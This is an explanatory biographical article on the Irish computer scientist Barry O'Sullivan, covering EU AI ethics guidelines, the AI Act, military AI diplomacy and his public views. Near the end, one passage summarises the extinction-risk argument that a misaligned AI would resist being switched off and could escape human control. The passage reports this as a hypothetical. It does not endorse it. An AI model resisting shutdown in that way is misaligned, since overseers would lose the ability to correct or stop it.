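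The group published 33 recommendations on 26 June 2019, many of them about skills and money. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) lists a European Transition Fund to help pay for retraining, an annual AI awareness day, and support for small and medium-sized firms, which account for 56% of turnover in Europe. The group also backed the spending plans the Commission and member states agreed in December 2018, with a target of at least €20 billion a year from public and private sources over the next decade.

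The recommendations on data include a scheme for people to donate their data for specific purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* (2019). Under some public contracts, governments could require companies to hand back data of general public interest so that others can use it. The group also wanted children to reach adulthood with a "clean data slate".

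The group warned against overly prescriptive regulation but went further than it had in the guidelines. It called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, one of Metzinger's red lines. It proposed sorting AI systems into risk classes, with stricter rules for greater risks, and advised governments not to give AI systems legal personality. It also asked policymakers to consider requiring that systems that could significantly affect people's lives be assessed, traceable and open to audit.

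Pachl thought the part on regulation was "rather watered-down". Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now also publicly condemned the document, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring and limits* (2019), which found that much of it only recommended further study. That fairly describes the group's request that governments "consider" compulsory assessment. The group asked more firmly for a ban on mass scoring, which became law.

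### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which set out policy options for consultation. It suggested binding requirements for high-risk AI. AI would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector with significant risks, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but usually not the second.

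Those requirements drew much of their content from the guidelines. The White Paper covered human oversight, robustness and accuracy, training data, record-keeping, and information for users. Many members of the expert group were nevertheless disappointed, according to *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background by two of them, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh. They argued that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. In Peschl's summary, they welcomed the emphasis on trustworthiness but complained that ethics was almost absent.

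In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which replaced the White Paper's two tests with lists of high-risk products and uses, such as AI in recruitment, education and policing. Makers would have to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) gives an estimate that 10–15% of all AI would count as high-risk. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate influence, also reports that large technology companies lobbied for makers to assess their own systems. The final Act allows this for most of the listed uses.

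EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the group's seven requirements in the proposal. It quotes a Commission footnote calling environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". The guidelines treat environmental and social well-being as a single requirement, so the footnote explains only one of the two omissions. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists all seven in its preamble and encourages organisations to follow them voluntarily. Environmental sustainability appears mainly in that voluntary part.

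Human oversight is one of the requirements that became law. Article 14 of the Act obliges the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people in charge can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, override its output and stop it. These points closely match the questions in the assessment list. A regulator can now check the welfare office's answers, and breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

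The Act also brought back some of the prohibitions that the guidelines had left out:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context |
| Automatic identification by face | Banned for live police use in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
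| AI that hides what it is | Allowed in general, but people must usually be told that they are dealing with AI |

The other main addition is a set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which the 2021 proposal did not specifically regulate. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The preamble includes problems of human control among the risks that deserve attention. The expert group had confined a similar subject to a footnote five years earlier.

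The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses until as late as December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

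O'Sullivan wrote in his 2023 CV, while the proposal was before the European Parliament, that the group's work had influenced EU policy and "in particular" the new approach to regulation. The texts support this, since the Act cites the guidelines by name and the 2019 recommendations include both the risk classes and the ban on scoring. He credits the group as a whole and doesn't claim to have written any part of the Act.

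### Other European and intergovernmental roles

In November 2019 O'Sullivan also became the external adviser to AI Watch, a project of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. AI Watch monitors whether the Commission and member states carry out the about 70 joint actions on AI that they agreed on in December 2018. It also tracks investment and the use of AI across Europe. O'Sullivan advised on strategy and helped design the process for collecting and checking information from national governments. He says the project gave the Commission documents each quarter to inform decisions on research funding and the uptake of AI.

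He also says he acted as an ambassador for the Commission in talks with officials from Japan and India about aligning their approaches. He has been an EU delegate to the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the EU launched in June 2020 to bring governments and outside experts together on questions such as responsible AI and data governance.

In 2021 O'Sullivan represented Ireland at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, which was preparing a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Department of Foreign Affairs nominated him as one of two Irish representatives on the committee that negotiated the text. The committee's members represented governments, unlike those of the Commission's expert group. They met in April and June and agreed on a draft, which O'Sullivan described as "sensitive to Ireland's interests". UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation,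 which is not legally binding, that November.

His role in GRACE, a research project involving the EU police agency Europol, is closer to the daily use of AI. Online services report suspected child sexual abuse material to the police, and according to O'Sullivan's CV, these reports have increased by 4,000% since 2014. Investigators cannot examine them all by hand. GRACE develops machine learning tools to help sort the reports so that officers can reach children in immediate danger sooner, beginning with simpler tasks such as removing duplicates.

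The police cannot freely pool this material to train a shared model. GRACE therefore uses federated learning, in which each force trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares what the model has learned, but not the files. Nine national police forces belong to the project. Europol's European Cybercrime Centre appointed O'Sullivan to chair the advisory board in June 2020, and he describes his task as making sure the project follows the strictest standards of governance.

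## Advice to the Irish state, military AI and public statements

Irish ministers have appointed O'Sullivan to five state bodies since 2019. Two of these bodies decide whether particular health studies may go ahead, and the other three only advise.

### Decisions on health research

The Minister for Health appointed him to the Health Research Consent Declaration Committee in 2019, according to his University College Cork profile. Irish law normally requires researchers to have a person's explicit consent before using their data in a health study. The committee can waive this requirement for a particular study.

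Suppose a hospital wants to find out which treatments help patients who arrive in intensive care unconscious. These patients cannot consent, and the study cannot be done without them. The researchers first need approval from a research ethics committee. They then apply for a "consent declaration", explaining which data they need and how they will protect it. They must show that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the public interest in asking for consent. The committee deciding on the declaration can refuse, agree, or agree with conditions, for example that the hospital asks patients who recover whether it may keep using their data. If it refuses, the researchers may not use the data without consent, but they can appeal to a separate panel.

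O'Sullivan has chaired the National Research Ethics Committee for Medical Devices since May 2021, when new EU rules on medical devices took effect. A company that wants to test a scan-reading AI tool on patients in several Irish hospitals applies to this one committee. The committee examines the study plan and the information patients will receive, and can ask for changes before giving an opinion. An unfavourable opinion is legally binding and stops the study throughout the country. The state regulator for health products also examines device studies, so a favourable opinion from the committee isn't always enough for a study to go ahead.

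He has a related role in Britain, where he became chair of the oversight board of Health Data Research UK (North) in 2020.

### Advice to ministers

O'Sullivan joined the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum in April 2022, according to the SFI Centre for Research Training in Artificial Intelligence's *Experts from Ireland's Science Community will advise Government* (2022). A junior minister chairs the forum, which supports the government's digital and AI strategies for business. Companies are well represented, and those attending in April 2026 included people from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Stripe, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026).

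The government set up the AI Advisory Council in January 2024, for an initial two years, to answer ministers' requests for advice and to raise subjects of its own. O'Sullivan is one of 15 people listed in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. The others include academics, founders of start-ups, a former trade union official, a lawyer at OpenAI and a head of public policy at Amazon's cloud business.

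In February 2025 the AI Advisory Council published recommendations on six subjects, without attributing any of them to individual members. On work, it had "high confidence" that AI would change which skills employers want, and thought it reasonably likely that the pace of change would be unprecedented in Ireland. It did not claim to know whether total demand for labour would fall. It therefore asked the government to pay for a public "AI Observatory" to track jobs, skills and investment.

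The Council took no position on whether the police should use facial recognition. If the government decided to allow it, the Council wanted a law that names the permitted uses, an independent test under Irish conditions before any purchase, and regular audits afterwards. It also proposed free generative AI tools for all teachers and students, an "AI Energy Council" to speed up clean power for data centres, and a possible law against making deepfakes of people without their consent.

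Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, promised that the government would consider the advice, according to The Irish Times' *Greater debate needed on AI impact on workplace and energy needs* (2025). The AI Office of Ireland is the later policy closest to the advice. The Council had asked for a central office to coordinate AI policy across all departments. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor on the Council, repeated the request before the Oireachtas committee on AI, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025). She also pressed for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test an AI product under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

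By August 2026 the AI Office had a chief executive and a board. The board includes Ahern and Alan Smeaton, another former Council member, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland's AI Office* (2026). But the government set up the office to coordinate how Ireland applies the EU's AI Act, a narrower job than the Council described. The Act already required Ireland to provide a sandbox and to name authorities to enforce the law, so the Council may have influenced the form of the office more than the decision to create it.

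O'Sullivan's newest appointment, in February 2026, is to the National Science Advice Forum. Its 12 members serve for three years without pay, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Lawless appoints first members of new National Science Advice Forum*. The forum assists the Government Science Advisor, the geneticist Aoife McLysaght, who also chairs it. O'Sullivan will advise mainly on AI and computer science, according to the Insight Centre's *Prof Barry O'Sullivan appointed to National Science Advice Forum* (2026).

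### Unofficial talks on military AI

In December 2023 the Irish government told the Oireachtas (2023) that human beings must make decisions about the use of force, and that nobody should develop or use weapons without human control. It argues for this position in a group of governmental experts that meets under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Ireland also attended a Dutch summit on responsible military AI in February 2023 and endorsed a US-led political declaration that November, according to the Oireachtas (2024).

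O'Sullivan works in Track II diplomacy, which runs alongside these official talks. He explains in VideoParliament's *Alice-Mary Higgins* (2026) that ministers talk to ministers on Track I, while experts on Track II explore subjects that governments cannot discuss openly. The people he meets there have often served in government or the armed forces. A retired general can test the other side's response by saying that his country could accept a ban on some weapon, whereas the same statement from a serving general would be an offer.

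O'Sullivan has been senior technology adviser at INHR, a US non-profit that helps smaller states and campaign groups deal with the UN and also advises on the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence services. *Dr. Barry O'Sullivan*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this role and lists him as a member of CNAS's AI Governance Forum. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Dr Barry O'Sullivan* describes him as a former fellow. Enterprise Ireland gave €15,530 for his project "AI Diplomacy: From Governance to Assurance", which ended in February 2026.

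O'Sullivan says that Track II talks reveal much more common ground than governments admit in public. Outsiders cannot easily check this or learn what the talks achieve, because they are held in private so that participants can speak freely. Neither CNAS nor the Geneva centre names an agreement or text that came out of his talks.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) grew out of the Dutch summit. O'Sullivan describes it as a group of experts who have worked out what responsible military AI would look like, in the hope of an eventual treaty. He says the United States has not signed up to the group's proposals.

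### Evidence to the Oireachtas

On 21 April 2026 O'Sullivan gave evidence to the Oireachtas committee on AI. In his opening statement, he advised politicians, investors and the public to approach AI with "considerable cynicism", according to the Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says*. He said people hear a great deal about extreme risks such as mass job losses or a threat to humanity's existence. He thought too little attention went to racial and gender bias, mental health, and social media platforms that use AI both to create content and to choose who sees it.

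He also called for international limits on military AI before its use becomes too common to restrict. He said there was broad support for banning unpredictable systems, fully autonomous weapons that target people, and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. His example of an unpredictable system was one that keeps learning while in use, and so can come to behave differently than it did in tests. He found less agreement on semi-autonomous systems, which leave some decisions to people.

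Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Dáil, the lower house, first questioned a different part of the statement. O'Sullivan had said that a Russian "dark ship" launched the drones that entered a flight path in December 2025, after a visit by Ukraine's president. Murphy asked for the evidence and pointed out that no minister had said as much. O'Sullivan replied that this was the view of the Defence Forces "to the best of my knowledge". Murphy proposed taking it up with them.

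Murphy then asked about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Citing +972 Magazine, he said that Israel had used AI to identify about 38,000 people as Hamas operatives, had found the results 90% accurate and had gone ahead on that basis. He asked whether this amounted to responsible use. "No, it doesn't," O'Sullivan replied, according to VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy* (2026). O'Sullivan said that AI should never take decisions about people's lives and that even 99% accuracy would not be adequate. On Murphy's figures, about 3,800 people would have been wrongly identified. The site's machine-made transcript doesn't label the speakers, and its summary credits some of O'Sullivan's answers to Murphy, but the questions and replies are easy to tell apart.

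Murphy also suggested that "responsible" military AI might be a contradiction in terms. O'Sullivan answered that he had spent ten years trying to hold back the military use of AI, and that commissions such as GC REAIM exist because civilian laws like the AI Act do not cover it.

Asked which states oppose the bans, O'Sullivan said that the UN expert group agrees on very little, but that every military officer he has met privately wants these weapons banned. When Murphy pressed him for the positions of the United States, Russia, China and Britain, he spoke of informal dialogues and did not go through each country's position. He doubted that the UN could force a debate, given the record of the most powerful states, but thought that Ireland was trusted enough to convene one.

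Human Rights Watch's *Opening statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered a week later, puts a binding treaty first. The organisation wants to ban weapons that target people or that operate without "meaningful human control", and to regulate the rest. It argues that control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, predict what it will do, and limit where and for how long it operates. A weapon that keeps learning in use could easily be too unpredictable to meet this standard. O'Sullivan also wants a treaty, but doubts whether the states with the most advanced weapons will negotiate one in public.

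Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, asked whether Ireland could pass its own law on autonomous weapons, since the AI Act leaves them out. O'Sullivan welcomed the idea and said Ireland should write the law as a model for other countries. He thought early action mattered because anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can start building an AI weapon, whereas nuclear arms are extremely expensive to acquire.

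Higgins was already preparing a bill, which she introduced with three other senators on 27 May. The *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Bill 2026* would prohibit developing, producing, using, transferring or investing in autonomous weapons (Oireachtas, 2026). The upper house took up its general principles on 17 June (Oireachtas, 2026).

She also asked about "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. O'Sullivan said that some well-known companies in Ireland do not watch closely enough where their exports end up. He warned that Ireland depends on importing such technology and that other countries' controls could cut off the supply.

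Darren O'Rourke, another member of the Dáil, asked what Ireland should do about gaps in the AI Act. O'Sullivan said that a small company on a local industrial estate would struggle to work out what the Act requires of it. In VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026), he called large language models "potentially really harmful" and difficult to classify, and mentioned people who develop forms of psychosis through talking to AI systems. He also raised the problem of people who ignore the law, such as terrorists, or campaigners who use AI to fake grassroots support.

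### Extinction, jobs and the limits of AI

O'Sullivan had argued before, in stronger terms, that present harms were being neglected. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. O'Sullivan told Silicon Republic that such talk was "at best, irresponsible", because it distracted from bias and from the need to make automated decisions fair and accountable. The threats to humanity that worried him were climate change, global poverty and the loss of human rights.

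He also rejected the risk itself. In *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor*, Fox quotes him as calling the idea "totally nuts" and saying that most AI systems were less smart than a pet dog. He said that if the companies really believed in the danger, they would try to turn the technology off.

The statement gave no argument, but signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, have given theirs elsewhere. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and nobody knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with a different goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve that goal afterwards. If it could also plan better than the people trying to stop it, they might permanently lose control of it. This argument concerns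 future systems, so the weakness of AI in 2023 does not refute it.

The signatories usually say that companies carry on because of competition, since a company that stops alone leaves the work to its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Congress to regulate the whole industry a few weeks before he signed. O'Sullivan's charge of inconsistency still has some force against chief executives who warn of extinction while building more powerful systems, but little against Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak about the dangers.

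Like the signatories, O'Sullivan argues for acting before it is too late, in his case on weapons. But armies already use some of the systems he wants to restrict, whereas the signatories were asking for precautions against something nobody had yet built.

His view of AI's effect on jobs has changed little. In 2023 he said that AI would take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that technology had never caused mass unemployment. He did expect business owners to gain more than workers from higher productivity, which he thought could feed political discontent. In April 2026 he still listed mass job losses among the risks that people hear too much about. The Advisory Council, however, left the effect on total employment undecided in its 2025 report and urged the government to prepare for several outcomes.

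Some of his doubts about what AI can do have held up better than others. He told Walsh (2023), in *Thinking about thinking machines*, "These systems can't reason, they can't really do mathematics." He also expected artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think as broadly as a person, to remain science fiction for a long time.

The remark about mathematics is now out of date. In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems require written proofs, so it is hard to describe the models as unable to reason.

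The Olympiad results do not settle O'Sullivan's doubts about AI's reliability. In the Irish Examiner's *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions*, he calls it "foolhardy" to think AI is close to completing even mundane tasks successfully every time. A model that solves most of a set of very hard problems may still fail at some easy ones, and an office that uses it for routine decisions needs it to be right nearly every time. In April 2026, nine months after the Olympiad, he told the Oireachtas that "major obstacles" remained to building systems that compete with people.

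### Present posts

Some of O'Sullivan's biographies are several years old and list posts that have since ended. The table gives the latest evidence for each post as of December 2026. His membership of the AI Advisory Council is uncertain, because its initial two years ended in January 2026 and the Law Society Gazette has since called two of his colleagues former members. The main grants for Insight and the doctoral training centre have also reached their planned end dates, although his university profile still lists him as director of both.

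| Post | Since | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor of computer science, UCC | 2010 | University College Cork profile, mid-2026 |
| Founding director, Insight at UCC | 2013 | Same profile; Rinn AI has succeeded Insight |
| Director, SFI Centre for Research Training in AI | 2019 | Same profile |
| Chair, National Research Ethics Committee for Medical Devices | May 2021 | Same profile |
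| Member, AI Advisory Council | January 2024 | Same profile; current membership uncertain |
| Visiting professor, Northwestern University | April 2024 | Same profile |
| Editor-in-chief, *ACM AI Letters* | July 2025 | Same profile |
| EU delegate, Global Partnership on AI | Start date not given | Same profile |
| Member, National Science Advice Forum | February 2026 | Insight Centre, February 2026; three-year term |
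| Leader of Rinn AI at UCC | July 2026 | The university's 2026 announcement of the centre |
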